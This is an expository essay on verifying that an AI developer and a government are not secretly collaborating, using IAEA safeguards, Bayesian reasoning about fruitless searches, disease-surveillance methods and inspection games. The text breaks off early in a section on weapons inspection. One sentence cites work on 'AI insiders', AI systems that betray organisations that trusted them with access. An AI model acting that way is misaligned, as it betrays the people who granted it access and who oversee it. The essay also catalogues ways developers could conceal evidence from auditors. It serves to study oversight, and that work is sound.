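# Verifying the absence of covert AI collaboration between developers and states

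## Covert collaboration and what a finding of absence claims

Covert collaboration between an artificial intelligence (AI) developer and a state is joint work whose existence, purpose or extent they hide from those entitled to know about it or likely to object. A developer here is a company or laboratory that trains its own AI models. It can offer a government models, engineers and computing power, and a government can offer money, data, chips and protection from regulators or rivals. Much of this trade is open. Dennis (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* that Google entered an agreement with the US Department of Defense in 2026 that allows classified military use of its models, and that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX/xAI also have clearance to deploy theirs on the Pentagon's classified networks.

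When a developer works openly with a state, people naturally wonder whether the two also collaborate in secret. A rival government may ask before signing an arms agreement, a legislature may ask its own executive, and a company's staff or customers may ask too. Anyone who wants to answer no has to establish a negative, and the people who know most are the two parties under suspicion.

American officials distinguish between covert and clandestine activity. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022) explains that Congress defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad in which the United States does not intend its role to be apparent or publicly acknowledged. The Pentagon uses *clandestine* for operations that the sponsor conducts in secrecy or concealment, typically hiding the act itself.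 When the CIA orchestrated the overthrow of Iran's elected government in 1953, the overthrow was visible but the CIA's role was secret. Covert collaboration on AI can take either form, and it covers more than the statutory definition of covert action. Congress excluded intelligence gathering and routine support to the military from that definition, but a developer that secretly tuned a model for a spy agency's analysts would still be collaborating covertly.

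The secret may be that an arrangement exists, or it may be the purpose of a publicly known arrangement. The US military had used Anthropic's Claude model in classified systems, and reportedly also in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that relays Al Jazeera's account. An outsider could not have learned anything about that operation from knowing who supplied the model. Whether such a use counts as collaboration depends on whether the company knew of it and helped. The extent of the work may also be secret. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records of four developers' military dealings that The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

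It also matters whom the parties hide the work from. In 1953 no statute obliged the president to tell Congress about an operation like the one in Iran. Since the Hughes-Ryan amendment of 1974, presidents have had to issue a finding that a covert operation is important to national security before spending money on it, and DeVine describes how later laws required them to notify the intelligence committees. A project can therefore be secret from the public but known to a few legislators. A minister who says that nothing is hidden might be telling the truth to an oversight committee but not to a foreign government.

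Some cases are borderline because the existence and stated purpose of the cooperation are public but its terms are not. The White House discussed a framework for testing the cybersecurity risks of advanced models with OpenAI and Anthropic and does not plan to release the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Officials finalised the framework in August and had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Semafor's columnist thinks the government has little worth hiding yet. That may well be right, but outsiders cannot tell how much is being hidden, so withheld terms keep suspicion alive even where they are harmless.

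### Four things that resemble it

Google's agreement with the Pentagon is publicly known, but the work under it is classified. According to the BBC, the deal allows any lawful use of Google's tools but rules out mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". OpenAI has also listed uses that its defence contracts bar, including directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such lists limit the purpose of the work but don't reveal its size, and a public contract could serve as cover for a larger project that neither party has announced, which would be covert collaboration.

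A state can also use a model without the developer's knowledge. For example, a company might publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), and an army might download them and secretly run the model on its own machines. The army's use is covert, but the company has not collaborated with it. It is harder to decide whether a company has collaborated when it suspects who its customer is and deliberately avoids finding out.

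In theft and smuggling, the developer or chip seller is the victim, or at least not a knowing partner. An engineer who copies unreleased weights for a foreign intelligence service is stealing them, and a broker who ships AI chips past export controls through a front company is smuggling. Someone who later finds the model on a government's computers would see the same thing whether a thief took it or the developer handed it over and falsely reported a theft.

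Assistance that the law compels under a secrecy order most closely resembles covert collaboration. A court might order a chatbot company to hand over one customer's conversations and forbid it to mention the order. The assistance is secret and the company takes part knowingly, but it has no choice. If its engineers then go beyond the order, for example by building the agency a permanent search tool that no court demanded, they have begun to collaborate. Such orders also make denials less useful as evidence, because a company under one cannot answer fully and truthfully about it, and its silence looks the same as a willing partner's.

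### The traces and who holds them

A joint project of any size uses resources, most of which leave records. The table lists the main records and who would normally hold them.

| Trace | What a joint project might leave | Held by the parties | Held by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Payments, investments, revenue with no clear customer | Company finance staff, budget offices | Banks, auditors, tax authorities |
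| People | Secondments, security clearances, engineers missing from their usual projects | Personnel departments, clearance agencies | The staff themselves, former colleagues |
| Computing power | Chips, electricity use, jobs that match no known product | Data centre operators' logs | Cloud providers, chip sellers, electricity suppliers |
| Model versions | A copy with refusals removed or with training on military data | The developer's model store, the state's machines | Outside testers, if anyone admits them |
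| Communications | Messages, calls, meetings | Both parties' servers and diaries | Telecoms companies, foreign intelligence services |
| Documents | Contracts, legal opinions, approvals, orders | Legal departments, ministry archives | Courts, oversight committees, journalists who sue |

Records in the last column are more useful to an investigator because a bank or an electricity supplier keeps its books for its own reasons. Model versions are the weakest trace by this measure, since a modified model may exist only on the developer's servers and a classified network, and an outside tester sees whichever version the developer provides. Money and computing power are better traces, although a government can return a favour with a lenient ruling, which leaves no financial record.

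People involved in a covert collaboration can disclose it without being asked. Dennis reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, and Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind and told the BBC why. But both objected to military work that was already public. A manager setting up a secret project would pick staff who did not object and tell each of them as little as possible, so the silence of a company's other employees is weaker evidence of absence than it looks.

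The traces also help to distinguish collaboration from similar cases. An army that runs downloaded weights leaves traces only on its own side. Theft may leave signs in the developer's security logs, but it involves no payment to the company and no meetings between its managers and the state. A secrecy order should leave a legal document and a short list of staff who carried it out. If an investigator finds payments, seconded engineers and a specially trained model together, theft is a poor explanation.

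Parties with something to hide will tamper with the evidence they hold. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, has to plan for this. Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) lists concealment methods that include overstating how much material has left a stock, borrowing material from another site during an inspection, replacing missing fuel with dummies, and obstructing inspectors' access. Each has a plausible counterpart in AI. A developer could record a secret training run as a series of failed experiments, fill empty racks with borrowed chips, or give testers the public version of a model instead of the modified one. It could also obstruct access on the existing grounds of classification or trade secrecy.

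### Correctness and completeness

Investigators usually check a declaration, which is one party's own statement of its activities, materials or contracts. The declaration is correct if its contents are true, and complete if it includes everything the party should have declared. According to IAEA training slides, verifying correctness gives assurance that a state has not diverted the material it declared, and verifying completeness gives assurance that it has no undeclared material.

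Correctness is easier to verify than completeness because the investigator can check each entry in the declaration. If a state declares forty fuel rods, an inspector can count them. If a developer declares three government contracts, an auditor can read them, follow the payments and interview the staff. Mistakes and lies show up as mismatches between an entry and the thing it describes. Completeness is harder to verify because an undeclared item has no entry to check, so the investigator has to search wherever the item might be. Finding one undeclared laboratory would refute a claim of completeness, but finding none on a single visit, however thorough, would not establish it.

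Verification gets harder as it moves beyond what a state has declared, as the IAEA's aims illustrate. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, in which a state accepts checks on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, the agency tries to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. For AI, an investigator would check that a declared contract pays for what it is supposed to, that a declared data centre runs only the declared work, and that there is no further project in another building or at another company. The declaration helps a great deal with the first check, somewhat with the second and barely at all with the third.

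For about two decades IAEA inspectors concentrated on what states had declared. In 1991 they uncovered a hidden nuclear programme in Iraq, a state with a comprehensive agreement, and in 1993 the agency began reforms to improve its checks on whether states' declarations were complete. Since 1999 it has drawn what it calls the broader conclusion for some states, which is that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. It bases this conclusion on evaluators having assessed all the relevant information available to them and seen no indication of diversion or of anything undeclared. This inference is only as good as the search, and the agency accepts that absolute assurance is impossible and offers "credible assurances" instead.

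Judging whether a declaration is complete also requires knowing what had to be declared. The IAEA calls material undeclared only if the state was obliged to declare it. Some of its agreements cover only listed items, and under those the agency looks for diversion or misuse of the items but does not search the state as a whole. A developer that voluntarily publishes a list of its government contracts is closer to that narrower arrangement. An auditor can test whether the entries are correct, but nobody can call the list incomplete until someone settles which dealings belong on it.

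### Putting a claim of absence in testable form

The claim "there is no collaboration" is hard to test because nobody can tell which discovery would refute it. To make it testable, investigators would have to name the parties, the kind of work, the period and a threshold size (the smallest collaboration that the search is designed to find).

A dispute over Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, shows what goes wrong otherwise. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo accusing Alibaba of giving technical support to Chinese military operations against US targets, and of handing customer data, including IP addresses, WiFi information and payment records, to the authorities and the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The newspaper could not verify the claims. Alibaba's spokesperson called the article's assertions "completely false", according to Hürriyet Daily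 News' *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US*. The accusation was also vague, since the memo gave no details of the alleged targets, according to Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025).

A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington added that his government would never require companies to collect or provide data located abroad "in violation of local laws". This denial is much narrower than it sounds. A company could volunteer data, or be required to provide data stored in China, without contradicting him.

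The words "military ties" also don't specify the kind of work. Alibaba's affiliation with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the Pentagon to list the company among those it says aid the Chinese military, according to WNYC's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD*. Alibaba could have that affiliation and never have worked on a military operation, so one person could prove the affiliation, another could disprove the operational work, and both could claim to be right about "military ties".

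Alibaba's denial could be rewritten along the following lines. The company has made no such statement, and the dates and amounts are only illustrations:

> Between 1 January 2024 and 31 October 2025, no company in the Alibaba Group knowingly gave the PLA, or anyone acting for it, (a) IP addresses, WiFi information or payment records of more than 100 customers outside China, or (b) computing capacity adding up to more than 100 H100-equivalents running for one month, or more than one person-year of engineering work, for operations against targets in the United States, whether or not Chinese law required it.

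(An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 AI chip.) The main merit of this version is that it could be shown to be false. An auditor would know to request data access logs, customer accounts, staff assignments and records of computing jobs. The word "knowingly" excludes theft and unwitting supply. The last clause covers compelled assistance, so a secrecy order could not make the statement technically true.

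The phrase about operations against the United States is still a weak point, because it is far easier for an auditor to see that the PLA rented servers than to see what it did with them. Removing the phrase would make the claim easier to check but also much broader, so an ordinary contract to host payroll for a barracks could refute it.

The IAEA defines its inspection goal for a nuclear site in a similar way. Inspectors must do enough to conclude that, during a set accounting period, nobody diverted one "significant quantity" or more and nobody secretly produced or separated weapon-usable material at the site. A significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The threshold is therefore based on the harm that inspectors want to prevent. It also applies to the total, since the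 agency plans for a state that removes small amounts over months as well as one that takes everything at once. The 100 H100-equivalents above are a total for the same reason, because otherwise a company could supply 90 a month indefinitely without breaking its commitment.

The agency's criteria for timely detection are harder to carry over to AI. They depend on how long it would take to turn nuclear material into bomb components, which the agency estimates at days for plutonium metal and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. But the recipient of a copied model can run it as soon as the file arrives. Copying also needs almost no computing power, so a threshold in chips would miss it. A claim meant to cover the handover of a model therefore needs its own clause, with a threshold of one copy.

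Once the terms are fixed, an investigator can at least try to estimate the detection probability, the chance that a given search finds a collaboration of the stated kind and size if one exists. The IAEA sets itself such targets, for example a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity of nuclear material within a given time. Calculating how much a fruitless search should lower suspicion requires this probability.

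## What probability theory says about searches that find nothing

Suppose a legislature's auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer and its government are hiding a joint project above some agreed size. The auditor carries out a search that would find such a project 60% of the time, and finds nothing. The auditor should now be less suspicious, and can use probability theory to calculate how much less.

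Suppose an auditor searches 1,000 equally suspect developers, about 200 of which have a hidden project. The search exposes 120 of the 200 and misses the other 80. It therefore finds nothing at 880 developers, and 80 of those, or 9.1%, have a project. When a search finds nothing, the auditor's suspicion of that developer should fall from 20% to 9.1%, which is a real improvement but far from enough to rule out a project.

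To put this generally, let p be the prior probability (how likely the collaboration seems before the search) and q the detection probability. The chance that a collaboration exists and the search misses it is p(1−q). The chance that the search finds nothing, for whatever reason, is 1−pq. Dividing one by the other gives the posterior probability, which is how likely the collaboration seems after the search:

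p(1−q) / (1−pq)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, applied to a search that finds nothing.

The arithmetic is easier in odds. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, and a fruitless search multiplies the odds by 1−q. Here 1−q is 0.4, so the odds become 1 to 10, which is 9.1% again. If a second, equally good and fully independent search also finds nothing, the odds fall to 1 to 25, or 3.8%. If the second search would miss exactly the same projects as the first, it was certain to find nothing once the first had, so the probability stays at 9.1%. Even a search that doesn't repeat an earlier one lowers the probability only from 20% to 18.4% if q is only 10%.

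Finding nothing is evidence of absence whenever the search had any chance of success, despite the common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, has a short proof. The prior is a weighted average of the probability one would hold after finding something and the probability one would hold after finding nothing. If finding something would raise the probability, finding nothing must lower it to keep the average equal to the prior. In the auditor's case, the search had a 12% chance of finding a project, which would have raised the probability to 100%, and an 88% chance of finding nothing, which lowers it to 9.1%. The weighted average is 20%, the same as the prior.

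The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is still a good warning, because finding nothing can lower the probability by too little to matter. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, were worried about clinical trials that doctors call "negative" because the difference between two treatments was not statistically significant. They describe a trial of two treatments for variceal bleeding (bleeding from swollen veins, usually in the gullet). The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. If the treatments had really differed by the amount the researchers considered worthwhile, the trial would have had a 5% chance of showing a significant result. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

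Treating that trial as a search with q at 5% lowers a prior of 20% to 19.2%. Even that drop is too large. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time, so a trial of two identical treatments also has about a 5% chance of a "significant" result. The trial was therefore about equally likely to come out negative whether or not the treatments differed, and nobody should have changed their mind because of it.

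The same problem can arise when investigators look for covert collaboration, since an innocent company may do things that look suspicious. If a search raises a false alarm in a fraction f of innocent cases, a clean result multiplies the odds by (1−q)/(1−f) instead of 1−q. With q at 60% and f at 20%, the auditor's 20% falls to 11.1% instead of 9.1%. The simpler formula applies if investigators follow up each alarm until they know whether it was false.

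Altman and Bland advise anyone who hears that there is no evidence for something to ask first whether there is any information at all. The same question applies when an official says there is no evidence of covert work between a developer and a state, because often nobody has looked. Martin and Mercer (2025) make this point in *I'm Sorry Dave* about AI insiders, meaning AI systems that betray an organisation that has trusted them with access. They are not surprised that few cases have come to light, because no one is actively searching for them.

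The result also depends on the prior. The table gives the probability of a collaboration after a search that found nothing.

| Prior probability | q = 10% | q = 60% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 28.6% | 9.1% |

Two people who start at 5% and 50% will still disagree after a search with q at 90% finds nothing, but both will have lowered their estimates a lot. If q is 10%, their estimates will barely change. A government and its critics who argue about whether a weak inquiry settled anything are therefore mostly arguing about their priors.

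### Estimating the detection probability

Historians face a similar problem when they infer that something did not happen from the fact that no surviving author mentions it. Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, sets out a way of judging such arguments that the philosopher Timothy McGrew proposed. The historian estimates how likely the author was to notice the event, how likely the author was to record it after noticing it, and how likely the record was to survive and reach historians. Multiplying these together gives an estimate of q. (Strictly it is a lower bound, since evidence might also arrive by some other route.)

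If each of the three steps has a probability of 90%, their product q is 73%, and silence lowers the probability of the event from 50% to 21%. If each step has a probability of 67%, q is only 30%, and the probability of the event falls only to 41%. So a historian can think each step was probable and still have a weak argument from silence.

Milstead applies the method to a Victorian dispute about the Gospels. Walter Cassels argued that the second-century bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the church historian Eusebius never mentions that he did. For Eusebius to provide evidence that Papias knew them, six steps had to succeed. Papias had to notice, record and leave a surviving record, and then Eusebius had to do the same. If each step has a probability of 0.6, q is under 5%, and Eusebius's silence is almost no evidence that Papias did not know these Gospels.

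The public is often in the same position with secret work, because it has to infer what is in an agency's files from an oversight committee's silence. The committee would disclose a collaboration only if an official noticed that the project needed reporting, wrote it down and sent it to the committee, and committee members then understood it, decided to disclose it and got the disclosure past the classification rules. If each of these steps has a probability of 0.8, then q is 26% and the committee's silence lowers a prior of 20% to 15.6%. The calculation is crude, but it shows an investigator which steps to try to improve. A rule that obliged the committee to disclose would probably raise q more than a more diligent official would.

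Silence from the suspected parties differs from a search that finds nothing, because the parties choose to be silent. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* models cases where a source would like its audience to believe something but is also under pressure to be accurate, and concludes that silence in such cases suggests the source does not believe what it would like to say. On this view, a company that would benefit from denying a report, and usually denies false ones, adds to suspicion when it stays silent. But many companies decline to comment on any government work, and others may be under secrecy orders. Their silence is about equally likely whether or not the report is true, so it is weak evidence.

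Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the probabilistic account. He points out that researchers who study the Earth's distant past usually don't expect to find evidence even of things that happened, yet they regularly appeal to its absence. He thinks they are right to do so because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. This seems like good advice for an auditor. If two diaries record a meeting but the auditor finds no minutes, the auditor should ask whether anyone took minutes, who kept them, and whether a classification officer removed them. This is a reason to continue the search, but it does not make a search with a low q more reassuring.

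### How many records to read

Sampling is one of the few cases in which an investigator can calculate q instead of estimating it. Suppose that a developer hands over 300 contracts and payment records, and the auditor has no time to read them all. Let N be the number of records, d the number that are false, and β the chance of missing all the false ones that the auditor is willing to accept. If the auditor reads n records chosen at random, any particular false record escapes with probability 1−n/N. All d escape with a probability of about (1−n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives

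n ≈ N(1−β^(1/d))

If 10 of 300 records are false and the auditor accepts a 10% chance (β) of missing all of them, the auditor needs to read about 62 records. The exact chance of missing all ten is then 9.5%, so the approximation slightly overstates the risk. IAEA inspectors use the same kind of rule to decide how many items to measure.

The number of false records matters much more than the total number of records. If 100 records out of 3,000 are false, the same proportion as 10 out of 300, the auditor needs to read 69 records instead of 62. If only one record out of 300 is false, the auditor needs to read 270. This is a problem because a covert collaboration might well involve a single contract. If the auditor reads 62 of 300 records and finds nothing wrong, a 20% suspicion of ten false contracts falls to 2.4%, but a 20% suspicion of one false contract falls only to 16.6%. With 300 contracts,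 it would be better to read them all.

*Missing data as data* describes a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event never occurs in n reports, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n. After 62 clean records, the rate of false ones could still be as high as 4.8%, or about fourteen of the 300 records.

These calculations assume that the auditor recognises a false record on reading it, but a false contract for "cloud services" may look exactly like a real one. If the auditor would spot only half of the false records, reading 62 leaves a 34% chance of missing all ten, and the auditor has to read 124 to bring that back down to 10%. The rule also requires the auditor to choose the sample at random. It covers only the records that the developer handed over, so it can show that a declaration is probably correct but not whether it is complete.

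### Combining unlike sources

Most investigations draw on several kinds of evidence. An auditor might have financial records, interviews with staff and a review of computing logs, none of which is a random sample. Veterinary epidemiologists have worked on a very similar problem. Governments that want to restrict imports of animals often have to show that their country is free of a disease, and their evidence comes from slaughterhouses, hunters, laboratories and farms.

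*Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) introduced a method that uses scenario trees. Vets start by assuming that the disease is present at a stated level, the design prevalence, which plays the same role as the threshold size in a search for collaboration. They then follow one animal through a series of branches: whether it belongs to a high-risk group, whether it is infected, whether anyone tests it and whether the test works. Multiplying the probabilities along the branches gives the chance of detecting the disease through a single animal. From this they calculate the survey's sensitivity, the chance that the whole survey detects the disease, which corresponds to q. For independent surveys, they multiply each survey's chance of missing the disease to get the chance that all of them miss it. *Review state-of-the-art of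 output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* describes scenario trees as the current reference method for complex surveillance systems.

An auditor can combine searches in the same way. Suppose that a financial audit would find an existing collaboration 40% of the time, interviews 30% and a review of computing logs 25%. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.75, or 31.5%. The combined detection probability q is therefore 68.5%, and a prior of 20% falls to 7.3% when none of them finds anything, although no single search would be very convincing by itself.

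Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011), in *Combining information from surveys of several species*, applied the method to *Echinococcus multilocularis*, a fox tapeworm that can cause a fatal disease in people. Sweden, Finland and Norway required owners to treat dogs and cats for worms before bringing them in, and they needed evidence that the parasite was not already there. The researchers combined ten years of tests on foxes, raccoon dogs, pigs, wild boars and rodents, all of them negative. Starting from a prior of 50%, they estimated a 98% or 99% probability that each country was free of the parasite at the end of 2009.

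Some of their sources contributed far more than others. Swedish inspectors checked the meat of 47,310 wild boars in 2009, and the researchers gave this a 3% chance of revealing the parasite. Testing just 300 foxes, with a test that detects four infected foxes in five, would have about a 91% chance if 1% of foxes carried the parasite. The figure for boars was so low because the researchers assumed that infection was much rarer in boars than in foxes, and that an infected boar would probably be missed because the inspector would overlook the liver lesions or fail to send a sample, or the laboratory would misread it. They estimated that training inspectors and testing every suspicious lesion could raise the chance to around 85%. Similarly, an auditor who has skimmed 50,000 public procurement notices may have learned less than one who has read a few dozen bank records closely.

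The method loses some information because it records only whether each source found something. Altman and Bland give the example of 24 trials of drugs, mostly streptokinase, that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five trials showed a statistically significant benefit, but pooling all 24 showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Similarly, suppose an auditor finds three independent facts that are odd but innocent-looking, each twice as likely if there is a collaboration as if there isn't. Together they should raise the auditor's estimated probability of a collaboration from 20% to 67%, but recording each one as "nothing found" would lower it.

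### What happened in Sweden

The Swedish result is a rare case where someone calculated the probability of absence and the answer later became known. The paper came out in February 2011, and researchers first detected the parasite in Sweden that same month, according to *A semi-automated magnetic capture probe based DNA extraction and real-time PCR method*. *Support for targeted sampling of red fox (Vulpes vulpes) feces in Sweden* (Miller, Olsson and colleagues, 2016) reports that the infected fox had been shot on the west coast in 2010, and that a nationwide survey of 2,985 foxes then found three more infected animals, about 0.1% of those surveyed, in three different regions.

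It would be unfair to call the calculation wrong. Wahlström and colleagues asked whether at least 1% of foxes had the parasite, and probably fewer did. They also tried a threshold of 0.05%, which lowered the probability that Sweden was free of the parasite from 99% to 54%, and they suggested that the parasite might already be established below the level they had assumed. But someone who read only that Sweden was 99% likely to be free of the parasite would have drawn a much stronger conclusion than the data allowed.

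An auditor can avoid this by giving a separate result for each size of collaboration. Suppose that the 20% prior consists of 5% for a large project and 15% for a small one, and that the search would find a large project 90% of the time and a small one 10% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a large project falls to about 0.5%, but that of a small one is still 14.4%. A single combined figure of 14.9% would not show that the search had almost ruled out a large project, which was the more important possibility.

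Miller and colleagues then showed that a search can work much better when the searchers know where to look. They collected droppings in fields that looked suitable for the rodents that carry the larvae, rather than sampling foxes across the country. They found the parasite in 41 of 714 samples and in all four regions they studied, including two where nobody had known whether it was present. At one site, 13 of 25 droppings contained it. The parasite occurs in small clusters, so a search spread evenly over the country mostly covers places where it is absent.

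Covert projects are probably clustered too. Suppose a developer has 1,000 engineers, 50 of whom hold security clearances, and five of the cleared engineers are working on a secret project and would admit it if asked directly. An auditor who interviews 20 engineers at random from the whole company has about a 10% chance of reaching one of the five, but interviewing 20 of the cleared engineers at random raises the chance to more than 90%. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* applies the same logic to cattle diseases in Switzerland, where researchers chose as many farms as possible from the high-risk groups to keep the sample small. The auditor has to be right about where the risk lies, though, and developers can read the same guidance and staff the project with engineers the auditor is less likely to interview.

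### How a finding ages

A clean result describes the world on the day the search ended. A collaboration might start the next week. Vets allow for this by adding a yearly chance that the disease enters the country, and the rule is the same for a collaboration. If the probability is x today and the chance that a new collaboration starts within a year is a, then a year later it is

x + a − xa

With x at 9.1% and a at 5%, the probability is 13.6% after one year, 18.0% after two and 22.1% after three. Within three years, the auditor is more suspicious than before the search, without having learned anything new. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, a report on a fatal brain disease of deer, makes the same allowance when combining evidence from several years.

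Regular searches keep the probability of a collaboration down but cannot reduce it to zero. If the auditor repeats the 60% search every year and the yearly chance of a new collaboration stays at 5%, the probability eventually settles at 3.5% just after each search and rises to 8.3% just before the next. To lower it further, the auditor would have to search more thoroughly or more often, or make collaborations less likely to start. Wahlström and colleagues reached a 99% probability of absence for Sweden, despite a yearly chance of introduction that they called rather high, because the Swedish surveys were very sensitive in most years.

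The 5% is a judgement and should change with events. There is reason to raise it if a developer has just obtained clearance to work on classified networks, or if a government has just gone to war. A finding about a fixed past period, such as 2024, does not go out of date in this way, because no new collaboration can start in that period. It may even become more reliable as staff leave and archives open, although records may also disappear.

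### If the detection probability is a guess

These calculations depend on q, which nobody knows for a covert AI collaboration. An auditor can calculate q from sampling only under strong assumptions, and most other estimates are opinions. If q for the auditor's search could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, the posterior could be anywhere from 14.9% down to 4.8%.

Even in veterinary work, where researchers can check their tests, the results depend heavily on assumptions. For farmed red deer in Sweden, the chronic wasting disease report puts the chance that surveillance would detect the disease at 12.8% if 1% of the deer on infected farms have it, and at 43.4% if 5% do. Wahlström and colleagues assumed that the laymen who dissected rodents in Sweden were a tenth as good at spotting the parasite as the biologists who did this in Finland. Assuming equal skill would have raised the Swedish survey's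 estimated yearly sensitivity from 20% to 88%.

Checking a method against known cases helps, but known cases tend to be the ones that are easy to find. In a trial on 87 wild foxes, one laboratory test for the tapeworm detected 83.6% of the infected animals, including 93.3% of those with many worms but only 40% of those with twenty or fewer. Estimating q from past scandals has the same problem, because those collaborations are the ones that were found. Wahlström and colleagues also lowered their estimate for the best available test because Swedish laboratory staff had never seen a real case, and hardly any auditor has seen a covert AI programme.

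Investigators might do better to plant test cases. A developer's auditors could insert a few invented contracts into the files, or a few disguised computing jobs into the logs, and count how many the reviewers catch. This would measure how well reviewers spot what is in the records they receive, but not how likely records of real collaboration are to reach them.

The calculation is still useful. An investigator who gives a range for q lets others dispute it, which they can't do if the investigator says only that "extensive inquiries found nothing." Some conclusions also hold for any reasonable estimate of q. For example, if q is below 50%, a single search that finds nothing cannot even halve the odds that a collaboration exists.

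### Shared blind spots

A more serious problem is that seemingly independent searches may fail for the same reason. Two auditors may both rely on one classification officer to hand over the files, and if the officer withholds them, both auditors will miss the project. A parliamentary committee and a newspaper may both miss it because they depend on former employees who were never on the project and knew nothing about it.

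Partial overlap is probably more common than complete overlap. Suppose that half of all covert collaborations are crude, and a search would find those 90% of the time, while the other half are careful, and a search would find those 30% of the time. The average q is 60%, as before, and one fruitless search lowers the probability of collaboration from 20% to 9.1%. But the chance that any surviving collaboration is a careful one has risen from 50% to 87.5%. If the auditor repeats the search, even with a new team, its detection probability is therefore only 37.5%. A second fruitless search lowers the probability of collaboration to 5.9%, compared with 3.8% if the two searches were independent.

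The effect gets worse as searches accumulate. Suppose the initial probability of collaboration is 20%, and there is a 10% chance that any collaboration would be somewhere no search can reach, such as a classified network that auditors may not enter. The probability of collaboration then stays above 2.4% even after a hundred perfect searches of everything else. At that point another audit of the same kind is a waste of money, and the investigator should look for a source that would fail for different reasons, such as electricity records or a foreign intelligence service.

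### When the hider adapts

A company and a government can move their collaboration to avoid inspection, unlike a tapeworm, which does not change hosts because vets have started to test foxes. This undermines any estimate of q based on what past collaborations looked like. Game theorists study the problem through inspection games, in which an inspector decides where and when to look and an inspectee decides whether, where and when to break the rules, each anticipating the other. Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty developed much of this theory with nuclear safeguards in mind.

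For example, a secret project could be in the developer's main data centre or at a foreign subsidiary, and the auditor has time to search only one of them. A search would find a project in the data centre 90% of the time, but one at the subsidiary, where records are poor, only 30% of the time. If the auditor always picks the data centre because searches work better there, the project will be at the subsidiary and the auditor will find nothing. The auditor might then report a detection probability of 90% when the true figure is zero.

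The auditor's best policy is to choose at random, with odds that make the two hiding places equally risky for the hider. The auditor should search the data centre a quarter of the time and the subsidiary three quarters of the time. The chance of detection is then 0.25 × 0.9 = 22.5% if the project is at the data centre and 0.75 × 0.3 = 22.5% if it is at the subsidiary. This is much lower than the 90% chance of finding a project at the data centre by searching there, but the hider can't reduce it, even knowing the auditor's policy. If the search finds nothing, a prior of 20% should fall to 16.2%, rather than to the 2.4% that an auditor who always searches the data centre would claim.

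The timing of inspections matters in the same way. Suppose an auditor promises one surprise visit a year, in a quarter chosen at random. The developer can wait for the visit and start a project the next day, knowing that there will be no other until January. The project then has no chance of being detected by a visit that year, even though each quarter had a 25% chance of being chosen. This strategy fails if the auditor decides at random each quarter whether to visit, so that a visit in March does not make one in June less likely.

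Inspection games also show when the prospect of a search prevents a collaboration from starting. Suppose the parties gain G from a collaboration that stays secret and lose L if someone exposes it. They expect to benefit only if the chance of exposure is below G/(G+L). If L is four times G, a 20% chance of exposure is enough to deter them. That is far easier to achieve than the detection probability an auditor needs to be confident after the fact that no collaboration occurred. An inspector who credibly commits to random searches with a chance of exposure above the threshold can justify a low prior probability of collaboration before examining any documents.

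However, deterrence depends on someone imposing the loss. When a state is one of the parties, it may be able to shield the developer from prosecution, classify the evidence or compensate the company for a scandal. If the loss from exposure is only a quarter of the parties' gain, the inspector needs a detection probability above 80% to deter them. Foreign governments, shareholders and courts outside the state's control could still impose losses, so deterrence probably varies a great deal between countries.

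The inspector also needs access to every place the hider can use. If the auditor in the example may not enter the subsidiary, the guaranteed detection probability is zero, however good the search of the data centre. This is somewhat too pessimistic, because the parties would have to move chips, staff and money to the subsidiary and might leave traces. But those traces help only if the auditor has a right to follow them.

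## How weapons inspectors look for undeclared activity

Weapons inspectors rarely have the right to go everywhere, and the IAEA has the longest experience of working under that limit.

### Checking the declared material

A state with a comprehensive agreement sends the agency a list of its nuclear material and the designs of the plants that handle it. The agency and the state divide each plant into zones, and the operator has to measure whatever crosses a zone boundary. About once a year the operator takes inventory, and inspectors come to check the result.

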